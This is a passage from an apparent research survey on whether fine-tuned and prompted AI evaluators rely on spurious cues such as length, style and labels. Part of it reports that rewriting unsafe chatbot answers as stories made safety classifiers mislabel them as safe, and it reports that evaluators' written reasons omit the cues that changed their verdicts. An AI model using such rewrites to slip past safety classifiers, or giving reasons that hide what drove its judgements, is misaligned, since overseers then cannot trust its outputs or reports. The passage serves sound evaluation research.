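The main weakness is that content was not tightly controlled. The rewriting models had instructions to preserve methods, values and findings, but the automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations, equations and code. Yang and Wang's failed whole-paper rewrites suggest that some claims may have changed too. Making a claim of novelty bolder can change the claim itself, so an evaluator that rates the new version differently may be responding to content rather than style.

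### Output style and fine-tuned evaluators

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety classifiers, which are models fine-tuned to label a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. Another language model rewrote 100 answers, half of them unsafe, as bullet points, as a formal news report and as a story. Human annotators who could not see the original labels gave the new versions the same labels in 99–100% of cases.

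The story style caused the most errors. The share of unsafe answers that the evaluator labelled safe rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. For LLaMA Guard, the share fell from 4% to 2%, but the model labelled more safe answers as unsafe. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four.

Each percentage is based on only 50 unsafe answers, so WildGuard's increase is five answers and HarmBench's is twelve. The human labels show that the rewritten answers were still unsafe, though some may have become less blatantly unsafe. Eiras and colleagues did not test the models before fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning caused the sensitivity.

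Reward models have a similar weakness. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that small changes to the input sharply reduced the accuracy of leading reward models, in some cases to well below chance. Its 28 transformations are meant to preserve either the meaning or the ranking of the answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, cautions that some of the transformations may not preserve the meaning perfectly.

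### When a language model does the rewriting

Most of these experiments use a language model to make the edits. The model adds its own style, and an evaluator may respond to that style instead of the cue. Yang and Wang cite evidence that language-model evaluators judge text differently when they generated it themselves. Amirshahi and colleagues do not control for this, so their results cannot separate a preference for polished writing from a reaction to machine-written text.

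The problem is worse if the developer rewrites only one class of items. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned classifiers to decide whether the idea in a review sentence came from a person, a language model or both. The label is the idea's origin, not its quality. To remove stylistic cues from the test set, they had GPT-4o rewrite the machine-written sentences as short, plain statements. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 90 to about 60.

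This fall suggests that the classifiers relied on style, but it doesn't measure how much. The researchers left the human-written sentences unchanged, so the rewriting introduced a new difference between the classes. Rewriting every sentence in the same way would have avoided this. The rewriting also removed recommendations and evaluations, which are part of what a reviewer contributes.

A cleaner test in the same study required no rewriting. The classifier also received the sentences before and after the one it was judging, and Zou and colleagues replaced these neighbours with sentences from unrelated reviews. F1 was 0.92 with the real neighbours, 0.93 with replacements that had the same label as the originals, and 0.32 with replacements that had a different label. Since same-label replacements did no harm, the classifier must have relied on signs of authorship in the surrounding text.

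There are several ways to reduce the problem:

- A program can make simple edits, such as changing the template or removing a header, without adding any style.
- If a model has to rewrite, it can produce a neutral version as well, so that both texts in the comparison carry its style.
- It can also push the cue in two directions, as Li and colleagues did.
- A second rewriting model shows how far the result depends on the first. Under the standard prompt, the difference between the two evidence versions was 0.30 points with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter and 0.63 with Opus 4.8.

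### Tests on evaluators trained on peer review

Few of these tests cover evaluators fine-tuned to review papers. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) included two, DeepReviewer and the older Reviewer2, along with prompted evaluators in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They made 540 surface edits to 133 accepted papers, such as switching between British and American spelling, adding small language errors or moving tables to the end. Another 391 edits damaged the logic, for example by shrinking a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. Human annotators judged that about 90% of a sample of the logic edits made the paper less sound.

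On average, the surface edits hardly changed the reviews, but individual reviews varied widely, most of all for the two fine-tuned systems. When a language model compared the points in DeepReviewer's reviews before and after a surface edit, the overlap was 0.27, where 1 means identical points. For GPT-4o-mini with a generic prompt, it was 0.57. Part of this gap may be random variation, because the fine-tuned models used their default settings while the prompted ones ran at a temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness. Reviewing the same unedited paper several times would show how much the reviews vary by chance.

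Damaging the logic did not change any system's ratings, tone or attention to soundness significantly more than the surface edits did. Dycke and Gurevych confirmed that the method could detect such an effect by simulating a reviewer that mentioned each flaw and lowered its rating, which produced a clear difference between the two kinds of edit. DeepReviewer's reviews were no more sensitive to faulty reasoning than to spelling, so its stable average is not a sign of good judgement.

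Yang and Wang tested two released text-only versions of PaperScorer with 3 billion parameters each, one trained on ICLR papers and the other on arXiv papers. Across 3,323 paragraph rewrites, the score changed by an average of 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100, in either direction. Ratings of different papers typically vary by more than 20 points, so the effect is small. Adding a single space to a paper moved the score about half as much as a rewrite did.

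The edits changed the scores so little that rounding errors in the planned 16-bit analysis were larger than the changes. Yang and Wang had to repeat the scoring in 32-bit precision. A developer can detect this problem by scoring a few edited papers in both formats.

They also deleted a result from each paper and compared this with deleting a similar amount of background text. Across 93 papers, the scores did not detectably differ between the two deletions. This does not prove that the models ignore results, because six of the 20 deletions checked had left the paper incoherent, and the confidence intervals allowed an effect as large as that of an average rewrite.

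The small response to rewording is mildly reassuring, but the rewrites changed only one paragraph, a small part of a paper, and kept its structure and most of its length. Yang and Wang also tested a compressed version of DeepReviewer, but that result is inconclusive because the model failed their check that the method could detect agreement between evaluators.

No test of this kind seems to have been published for CycleReviewer or OpenReviewer. The PaperScorer and DeepReviewer studies did not pad papers or edit page images, so it is unknown how much these two evaluators rely on length or visual layout.

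## Testing where the cue no longer holds

Editing tests one cue at a time, and the developer has to suspect the cue first. The developer can instead score the evaluator on a different set of unedited items, in which the features that went with good verdicts in training no longer do. This can expose a cue that nobody suspected. However, other things, such as the topics or the difficulty of the cases, also change, so a drop in accuracy can have several causes.

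### Choosing the test sets

Suppose a cue-only baseline is right on a share q of the test cases. If the evaluator's accuracy is A₁ on those cases and A₀ on the rest (its residual accuracy), then

accuracy = q·A₁ + (1 − q)·A₀.

An evaluator might be 80% accurate when the cue is right (A₁) and 40% accurate when the cue is wrong (A₀). It would then score 76% on a test set from the training source, where the cue is right 90% of the time, and 60% on a set where the cue is right half the time, even though A₁ and A₀ are unchanged. Harder cases or noisier labels would usually lower A₁ and A₀ themselves, so calculating both on the old and new sets helps to separate a lost cue from other causes of lower accuracy.

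A useful test set has a lower q than the training set. Papers from another venue or a later year may have a lower q, because templates, page limits and reviewers' tastes differ. Answers from newer language models may too, because these models write differently from those that produced the training answers. Pairs in which the worse answer looks better lower q the most, pushing it towards zero.

The developer should measure q on the new set, because the cue may still hold in data from a different source. In Konan and colleagues' regressions, length had almost the same weight on ICLR and arXiv, so moving a model from one source to the other hardly tests its reliance on length. The move is a better test of reliance on the number of sentences in the abstract, which had almost no weight on arXiv.

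### Pairs in which the worse answer looks better

LLMBar is a benchmark of paired answers to an instruction. It has one set of ordinary pairs and four sets of misleading pairs, in which the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four early fine-tuned evaluators on LLMBar, along with GPT-4 as a prompted evaluator and DeBERTa, a much smaller model that they had trained to classify answers.

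| Test set | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | DeBERTa classifier | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 62.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% | 62.0% | 93.5% |
| Neighbor (misleading) | 23.1% | 16.5% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 64.2% |
| GPTInst (misleading) | 26.1% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 42.4% | 76.6% |
| GPTOut (misleading) | 46.8% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 27.7% | 55.3% | 76.6% |
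| Manual (misleading) | 28.3% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 75.0% |

An evaluator that could not tell the answers apart would score about 50%, but the four fine-tuned evaluators scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on the misleading pairs. Auto-J was wrong on 79% of the Neighbor pairs, so it must have detected some difference between the answers and used it in the wrong direction. That difference was probably appearance, because the benchmark reverses the usual link between appearance and quality. Reversing the cue in the earlier worked example similarly lowered accuracy, to 10%.

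Auto-J's overall accuracy of 20.9% on the Neighbor pairs allows a rough estimate of how often it relied on appearance. If it chose the better-looking answer on some pairs and judged the others on their merits with 50–100% accuracy, it must have relied on appearance for 58–79% of the pairs.

Some of these evaluators can also answer "tie", which counts as an error and could push accuracy below 50% even without a reversed cue. Auto-J was right on 70% of the ordinary pairs, so it called at most 30% of them a tie. Ties would have to be about twice as common on the Neighbor pairs to explain its score there. Sample size is a problem only for GPTOut, which has 47 pairs. Guessing on 47 pairs would usually give an accuracy between 36% and 64%, so three of the four fine-tuned evaluators' scores on GPTOut are compatible with chance.

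JudgeLM was trained on labels from GPT-4, and on JudgeLM's own test set its verdicts matched GPT-4's 82% of the time. But it got most of the misleading pairs wrong, even though GPT-4 got most of them right. JudgeLM had apparently learned a different rule from GPT-4's, one that usually gives the same verdict on ordinary pairs.

The misleading pairs seem to measure a fairly general weakness. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that the error rates of thirteen models on these pairs correlated strongly with a separate set of robustness measures. But a developer should also test on the ordinary pairs, because an evaluator that always preferred the plainer answer would score 100% on the misleading pairs and do badly on the ordinary ones.

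### The claim that fine-tuned evaluators are only classifiers

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier" that has overfitted to its training data. To support this, they trained three models on the same judgements: the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna, which wrote its verdict as text; the same model with a classification layer in place of text output; and DeBERTa, which is about 20 times smaller. On JudgeLM's test set they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, so the larger model's ability to write added almost nothing. Their verdicts also resembled one another's (F1 scores of 83–85) much more than GPT-4's (64–65).

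The evaluators also performed poorly when the task changed. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers. When Huang and colleagues had them grade single answers, their grades correlated at only about 0.4 with the reference grades, compared with 0.86 for Prometheus, which was trained to grade. A version of Prometheus that compared two answers directly was right on only 25% of JudgeLM's test pairs. It reached 54% when it graded each answer separately and the researchers compared the grades. Telling Auto-J and Prometheus to judge one aspect, such as factual accuracy, made little difference to their accuracy on most of the tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM still used their usual output format when told to reason first.

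These experiments show a loss of flexibility, which differs from reliance on a spurious cue. An evaluator that can do only one task might still do it for sound reasons, and three models that learn the same labels well will tend to agree. The evidence about cues comes from LLMBar, where the DeBERTa classifier beat all four fine-tuned evaluators on every misleading set. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained to write fluent, wordy text also come to prefer it as evaluators. This may be part of the reason, but DeBERTa still scored well below 50% on three of the four sets, so the training data probably contributed too.

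The comparison with GPT-4 also mixes the effect of fine-tuning with that of model size. A fairer test would score each open model on the misleading pairs before and after fine-tuning.

### Evaluators from 2025 and 2026

More recent fine-tuned evaluators do better on the misleading pairs. *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) retested several older evaluators alongside its own system, ARJudge. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two newer open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The table gives the average accuracy over the four misleading sets.

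| Evaluator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B, fine-tuned | 25.9% |
| Auto-J-13B, fine-tuned | 27.8% |
| JudgeLM-7B, fine-tuned | 28.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B, fine-tuned | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-8B / 14B, fine-tuned on JudgeLM's data | 56.1% / 55.0% |
| The same, with further training by DPO | 59.6% / 57.1% |
| The same, with VERA's further training instead | 65.0% / 70.2% |
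| ARJudge, partly fine-tuned | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 83.4% |

The Qwen3 evaluators were trained on JudgeLM's roughly 100,000 answer pairs, yet they scored 55–56%, twice as high as JudgeLM-7B. The most likely reason is their newer base models. The comparison is inexact because the Qwen3 evaluators used a different output format and may not have been able to answer "tie". Their score suggests that appearance no longer dominates their verdicts, but it is still close to guessing. The larger Qwen3 model did no better than the smaller one.

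VERA's further training used about 31,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers. It gave extra weight to errors on verdicts that seemed unreliable. This training raised accuracy on the misleading pairs by 9 and 15 points. But on another benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at choosing the best of four answers to safety-related prompts fell from 81% to 50%. An evaluator can improve on one shifted test set and get much worse on another, so developers need to test on several.

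ARJudge's score is harder to attribute to fine-tuning. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B writes the analysis and can run short programs to check requirements such as a word limit, but an untuned copy of the model gives the final verdict. The system beats the untuned model alone by 16 points, so the analysis helps, but a fine-tuned model might still be swayed by appearance if it gave the verdict itself.

### Newer answers and unseen questions

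Developers often train an evaluator on answers from today's models and then use it on answers from later ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with olympiad-style mathematics problems. They split the models that wrote the answers into an older, weaker group that solved 17–26% of the problems and a newer, stronger group that solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so the evaluator could not use differences in style between models to pick the correct one.

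They fine-tuned three base models on 70,000 training pairs with SFT, with DPO and with both together. An evaluator got credit only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. The table gives the combined method's results on problems absent from the training data.

| Base model | Untrained: older → newer answers | Trained on older answers: older → newer answers | Trained on newer answers: newer answers |
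|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 → 27.8% | 58.5 → 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 → 29.1% | 56.7 → 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 → 38.0% | 71.4 → 65.2% | 71.1% |

Across all nine combinations of model and method, evaluators trained on older answers lost between 0.9 and 6.2 points on newer ones, 3.6 on average. The untrained models lost 3.5 points on average, so most of the drop seems to come from newer answers being harder to judge, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. This comparison weakens Singh and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuned evaluators struggle with the answers of newer models, but it is imperfect because the untrained models were already close to chance and had less accuracy to lose.

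Training on newer answers raised accuracy on those answers by an average of 4.1 points and lowered accuracy on older ones by 1.1. The evaluators had therefore learned something specific to one generation of answers, though it could be that generation's typical mistakes rather than a spurious cue. Continuing to train an old evaluator on newer answers helped less than training a new one. With DPO, the gains on newer answers from continued training were 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points for the three base models, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 from fresh training.

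The effect also depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, evaluators trained on older answers lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer ones.

Singh and colleagues compared fine-tuned evaluators' accuracy on new answers to mathematics problems from the training data with their accuracy on answers to problems they had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 4.9 points and at most 10.2. For models that had not been fine-tuned, the average difference was only 0.3 points, so the unseen problems were not much harder, and fine-tuning was responsible for the gap. The fine-tuned evaluators may have memorized the solutions to some training problems.

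A test set that reuses training questions makes an evaluator look better than it is. The same could happen with papers, since authors often resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere. Developers should keep all versions of a paper in the same set, either training or test.

### Whether fine-tuned evaluators resist bias better

Singh and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that fine-tuned evaluators are more robust than prompted ones to common biases, but they do not test it. They list style, length and the order of the answers among the biases of prompted evaluators. The claim seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. One of the sources cited for it is the paper that introduced JudgeLM, and JudgeLM was right on only 23–47% of the misleading pairs.

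The two positions are easier to reconcile if we treat order and appearance separately. Xu, Yu and colleagues measured how often evaluators kept their verdict when the two answers swapped places. On Auto-J's test pairs, JudgeLM kept its verdict 80% of the time and Auto-J 88%, compared with 65% for the untuned Qwen2.5-7B and 83% for GPT-4o. The two fine-tuned evaluators thus changed their verdicts less often than the small prompted model and about as often as the large one. On appearance, results on LLMBar support Huang and colleagues, at least for the evaluators they tested.

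Relying on appearance could make an evaluator's verdicts more consistent when the two answers are swapped, because the longer answer is longer in either position. On the misleading pairs, PandaLM, Auto-J and JudgeLM gave the same verdict in both orders 82–84% of the time but were right on only 26–28%. Passing an order-swap test is therefore no evidence that an evaluator doesn't rely on other cues.

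### Reading a drop in accuracy

PaperScorer's transfer results show why accuracy should be read together with AUC. If the scores of accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal spread, the best accuracy that any threshold can reach on a balanced set is

best accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The last column of the table applies this formula.

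| Model | Test papers | Accuracy | AUC | Accept / reject recall | Estimated best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR-trained, text | ICLR | 66.0% | 0.721 | 63 / 69% | 66% |
| ICLR-trained, text | arXiv | 59.5% | 0.723 | 28 / 91% | 66% |
| ICLR-trained, images | ICLR | 68.3% | 0.736 | 69 / 67% | 67% |
| ICLR-trained, images | arXiv | 64.2% | 0.719 | 50 / 78% | 66% |
| arXiv-trained, images | arXiv | 77.5% | 0.843 | 75 / 80% | 76% |
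| arXiv-trained, images | ICLR | 60.7% | 0.653 | 52 / 69% | 61% |

The ICLR-trained text model's accuracy fell 6.5 points on arXiv, but its AUC did not change. It ranked papers as well as before and scored most of them below its threshold, so it classified only 28% of the accepted papers as accepted. A lower threshold would bring its accuracy back to an estimated 66%.

The arXiv-trained image model lost 16.8 points of accuracy on ICLR, and its AUC fell from 0.843 to 0.653. Its accuracy was already close to the best possible with that AUC, so moving the threshold could not help. Konan and colleagues found a similar result when they adjusted image models' thresholds on a small labelled sample from the new source. Accept recall rose above 88%, but reject recall fell below 40% and accuracy stayed the same.

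A stable AUC does not rule out a loss, because the new papers may be easier to rank. Two prompted models that read page images scored higher on arXiv than on ICLR, with AUC rising from 0.690 to 0.736 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.692 to 0.743 for GPT-5.5. A text model trained on arXiv reached 0.815 there. The ICLR-trained text model might therefore also have improved on arXiv if everything it learned had carried over.

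Part of the arXiv-trained image model's fall in accuracy likewise comes from ICLR decisions being harder to predict. We can estimate this part using an image model trained on a smaller arXiv sample, about the size of the ICLR training set. It scored 71.5% on arXiv and 59.8% on ICLR, a fall of 11.7 points. A model trained on ICLR itself scored 68.3% on ICLR, so about 3.2 of those points reflect the harder test and about 8.5 reflect the different training source.

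A spurious cue that works only on arXiv could explain those 8 points, but so could the way rejections were inferred for arXiv papers, the revisions authors made after review, or differences in venue and topic. For example, some papers presumed rejected may never have been submitted to the conference whose template they use. The model may then have learned to recognize unfinished work, which is less useful for predicting ICLR's decisions. Reviewers in other fields may also have good reasons to value different things.

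Changing fewer things at once leaves fewer possible causes for a drop in accuracy. Konan and colleagues tested the ICLR-trained image model on the 105 ICLR papers in the arXiv test set. These papers had been through the arXiv collection's file preparation and labelling, but they came from the same venue as the training papers. Accuracy was 73.9% (95% confidence interval roughly 66–82%), with no sign of a loss. This suggests that the other venues and topics, more than the file preparation or inferred labels, caused this model's lower accuracy on arXiv as a whole. The evidence is thin, and there is no equivalent test for the arXiv-trained model, which learned from the inferred labels.

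### Later years

A later test set often has a different mix of verdicts as well as different cases. Xu, Razak and colleagues trained an evaluator on about 65,000 human-checked examples to separate critical from non-critical cases, then tested it on a later period in which the proportion of critical cases had changed substantially. Without further training, the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 score for critical cases fell from 78.8% to 58.8%, and its recall from 85.8% to 65.7%. F1 depends partly on how common critical cases are, so it can fall even if the evaluator treats each kind of case as before. Recall does not depend on how common they are, so its 20-point fall means that the later critical cases differed from the earlier ones in some way that affected the evaluator's verdicts. They may have lacked a cue or been of a new kind.

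Konan and colleagues trained models on ICLR papers up to 2025 and compared their accuracy on 2025 and 2026 papers. The image model's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 62.6%, and the text model's from 68.3% to 63.5%. Their retraining results only partly support their conclusion that such models need regular retraining. Adding 2026 papers to the training data raised the image model's accuracy by 3.9 points on 2026 papers, but also by 2.8 points on 2025 papers, so most of the gain was not specific to the new year. The text model gained only 0.2 points on 2026 papers. After retraining, both models were still 4 to 6 points less accurate on 2026 papers than on 2025 papers.

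A change in the review process may explain part of the remaining gap. In 2026, ICLR cut the rebuttal period short and reviewers could not raise their scores. The average ratings of accepted and rejected papers differed by 1.44 points, down from 1.67 in 2025. Konan and colleagues report that accuracy fell for PaperScorer, prompted models and DeepReviewer, which would fit if that year's decisions were harder to predict. But GPT-5.5, reading page images, scored 61% on the 2025 ICLR papers and 65% on those from 2026, so the year was not harder for every evaluator.

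## What an evaluator's explanations, confidence and internals can show

The tests in the last two sections need edited or newly labelled items. Reading the evaluator's explanations, or inspecting its confidence and internal activity, is easier because it can be done on papers the evaluator has already scored. These methods can suggest which cue to test, but most of them cannot show that the cue changes verdicts.

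### Written reasons

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompted evaluators mention the cues that sway them. The test used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, with an invented label added to each text, such as its date or its author's education. Six models, all since superseded, judged each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and briefly explained each verdict.

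The table shows the results for stories. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the evaluator chose the first story when that story had the favoured label ("2025" or "educated") and when it had the other label ("1950" or "uneducated"). The second figure is the share of all reasons that mentioned the label.

| Evaluator | Date: shift / mentions | Education: shift / mentions |
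|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5% | 74 / 13% |
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 19 / 3% |

The label does not decide every verdict, so an evaluator need not mention it every time. But a shift of 71 points means that at least 71 of the 100 verdicts changed when the labels were swapped. In each of those pairs, at least one of the two verdicts differs from what the evaluator would have given without labels. If the evaluator's reasons were complete, they would mention the label at least 35.5% of the time, half the shift. All twelve mention rates in the table are below half the shift.

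On the factual questions, two evaluators' reasons did mention the date labels. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma's reasons and 57% of Qwen's, and their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Labels that made little difference were also mentioned. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, it appeared in 25% of Gemma's reasons and 46% of Qwen's, but their verdicts shifted by 0 and −3 points. Whether a cue appears in an evaluator's reasons is therefore weak evidence of whether the evaluator used it.

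*The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025), an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, found the same pattern in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash when answers were labelled with a date or source. Both models favoured answers labelled "new" over those labelled "old", and answers attributed to experts over those attributed to other sources. Their explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

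An evaluator's explanation can also change when its verdict does not. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave prompted evaluators pairs of summaries with no labels, true labels, false labels or meaningless badges. They compared the explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same, and report that labels and badges substantially affected both verdicts and explanations.

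An evaluator's stated reason can be true even if it leaves out a cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. The paper also shows that mentions are hard to count, since its automatic detector agreed with human annotators only 80% of the time and often missed mentions. But a developer looking for cues can't find an omitted one by reading the stated reason, whether that reason is false or merely incomplete.

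These studies tested prompted evaluators, but the explanations of fine-tuned ones may reveal no more about the cues they use. PaperScorer gives no reasons for its scores. DeepReviewer and OpenReviewer learned to write reviews from human examples, which rarely say that a paper deserves acceptance because it is long or well laid out. Such a model could learn to base its rating on length and still write about novelty and experiments.

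### Confidence

An evaluator is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, the developer sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

A low ECE does not rule out a spurious cue. In the earlier worked example, formatting agreed with the decision 90% of the time. An evaluator that used only formatting would be 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while one that used only quality would be 70% confident and right 70% of the time, so both would have an ECE of zero. ECE distinguishes them only when the cue changes. If formatting becomes random, the first evaluator is still 90% confident but right only half the time, and its ECE rises to 0.40.

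Konan and colleagues calibrated PaperScorer by dividing its log-odds by a constant fitted on validation papers. Its expected calibration error was then 0.02–0.03. It was at least 70% confident on about a third of ICLR papers, and nearly 80% of those verdicts were right. The calibrated confidence scores can help readers decide which verdicts to trust on similar papers, but dividing by a constant doesn't change any verdict, so it cannot remove any reliance on a cue.

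*The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) compared calibration with shortcut use in five small language models fine-tuned on eight text-classification tasks. It counted a prediction as a shortcut if the words that contributed most to it were also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset. On news topics, all five models had an expected calibration error of about 0.01, yet 92–97% of their predictions counted as shortcuts.

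One study concludes that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but its results show only that good calibration and heavy shortcut use can occur together. On a grammar task, BERT had both the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.11, and the highest share of shortcuts, at 67%. On hate-speech detection, however, the models had high shares of shortcuts (92–95%) and were poorly calibrated (ECE of 0.36–0.48). The study's definition of a shortcut is also too broad, because it can count "awesome" as a shortcut for positive sentiment.

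### Word and feature attributions

Attribution methods divide a score among the parts of the input. One of them, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from an empty input b to the real input x and adds up how strongly the score F responds to each part i along the way:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions add up to the difference between the score of the real input and that of the empty one.

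Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, applied this method to three models trained to score school essays. Adding three words to a 350-word essay could change the predicted score by 50%. The added words received unusually high attributions and tended to occur with particular scores in the dataset. For the model built on BERT, however, most of the attribution went to punctuation, common words and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, so its attributions are little help in working out what it had learned.

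Another method, SHAP, estimates how much the score changes on average when a part of the input is added to different combinations of the other parts. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, fine-tuned models to rate teachers' feedback in transcripts of mathematics lessons. They used SHAP to rank the sentences in each transcript, asked prompted models to name the ten most influential ones, and then deleted the selected sentences one by one. Deleting the sentences selected with SHAP typically changed the scores more than deleting those the prompted models named, so SHAP was the better guide to which sentences mattered. However, it does not show whether a sentence mattered for its content or its style.

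Word attributions are a poor way to detect reliance on length. If an evaluator adds 0.0001 to the score for every word, length contributes 0.6 to the score of a 6,000-word paper, but each word's attribution is only 0.0001, so none stands out.

A developer can look for such cues by fitting a simpler model that predicts the evaluator's scores from countable features. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) did this for a fine-tuned essay scorer and applied SHAP to the simpler models. A measure of cohesion was the most important feature in every analysis. This measure combined word overlap between neighbouring sentences with how fully the response was developed, so its importance could partly reflect length. The paper also cautions that such features predict the simpler models' scores and the essay scorer may not compute them.

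### PaperScorer's attention maps and edits

Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next step. Konan and colleagues added up the weights from PaperScorer's last layer by section, at the point where the model outputs its verdict. The discussion received 37% of the attention, the experiments 28%, the methodology 15%, the introduction 9% and the background 7%.

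This could mean that PaperScorer relies mainly on results and conclusions. But the discussion also comes last, closest to the verdict, and language models often give nearby text more attention. Konan and colleagues call the map descriptive rather than causal. Moving the discussion elsewhere in the paper would help separate the effects of content and position.

In another experiment, a coding agent running GPT-5.5 edited 30 accepted ICLR 2026 papers that had low presentation scores and an acceptance probability of 0.45–0.50 from the text version of PaperScorer. The agent rewrote one section at a time, up to four times per section, which produced about 600 versions. It could change framing, order and technical detail, but not numerical results.

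Edits to the experiments and discussion raised the acceptance probability most, by 5.4–6.1 percentage points. Edits to the methodology raised it by 4.7 points, and edits to the introduction and background by 3.9–4.2. Konan and colleagues take this as support for the attention map, since both rank the sections in roughly the same order. The sizes match less well, because attention differed fivefold between sections while the gains differed by a factor of at most 1.6.

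The experiment is more informative about presentation. A gain of five points is enough to turn any of these borderline rejections into an acceptance, though the edits did not push papers above 0.7. Improving the narrative raised the score in the discussion and experiments but lowered it in the introduction. Adding evidence to the discussion usually lowered the score.

These results do not establish that PaperScorer relies on a spurious cue, for several reasons:

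- The gains appear to be the largest change among the four versions of each section. Even if edits moved the score randomly up or down, the best of four would usually be a gain.
- Konan and colleagues describe no control edits that would show how much the score moves after any rewrite.
- Some edits added definitions, equations or evidence from the tables, which are content as well as presentation.
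- The description is inconsistent about whether the agent saw PaperScorer's scores between edits. If it did, it could have searched for wording that the model favours.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) trained probes to predict whether a prompted evaluator would change its verdict if two answers swapped places. On 534 pairs, the probes' AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across four small models, compared with 0.51 to 0.78 for a baseline that used the evaluator's confidence, its choice and the answers' lengths. The probe can thus flag unreliable verdicts from a single run, but Shaik and colleagues stress that a probe's success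 does not show whether the evaluator uses the information.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) applied probes to 50 evaluators on LLMBar's misleading pairs. The evaluators' own verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, while probes trained on their activations were right 84.6% of the time. When the researchers removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Surface features therefore account for nearly half of the probes' advantage over the shuffled-label probes. The remaining advantage suggests that the evaluators' activations contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

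A probe for length would probably succeed on almost any language model, whether or not length affects the model's verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested for that effect in 41 evaluators by removing the direction in the activations that corresponds to length while each model was running. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, so the direction did influence verdicts, although removing it slightly overcorrected. Agreement with human labels did not improve.

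In one comparison, a common attribution method's ranking of internal components correlated only weakly with a ranking by the effect of disabling them (0.31, and 0.32 for reward models). The attribution method measures only a component's direct contribution to the output, but 82% of the biased effect passed through other components first.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers train it to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping most features at zero. They hope each feature corresponds to something recognizable.

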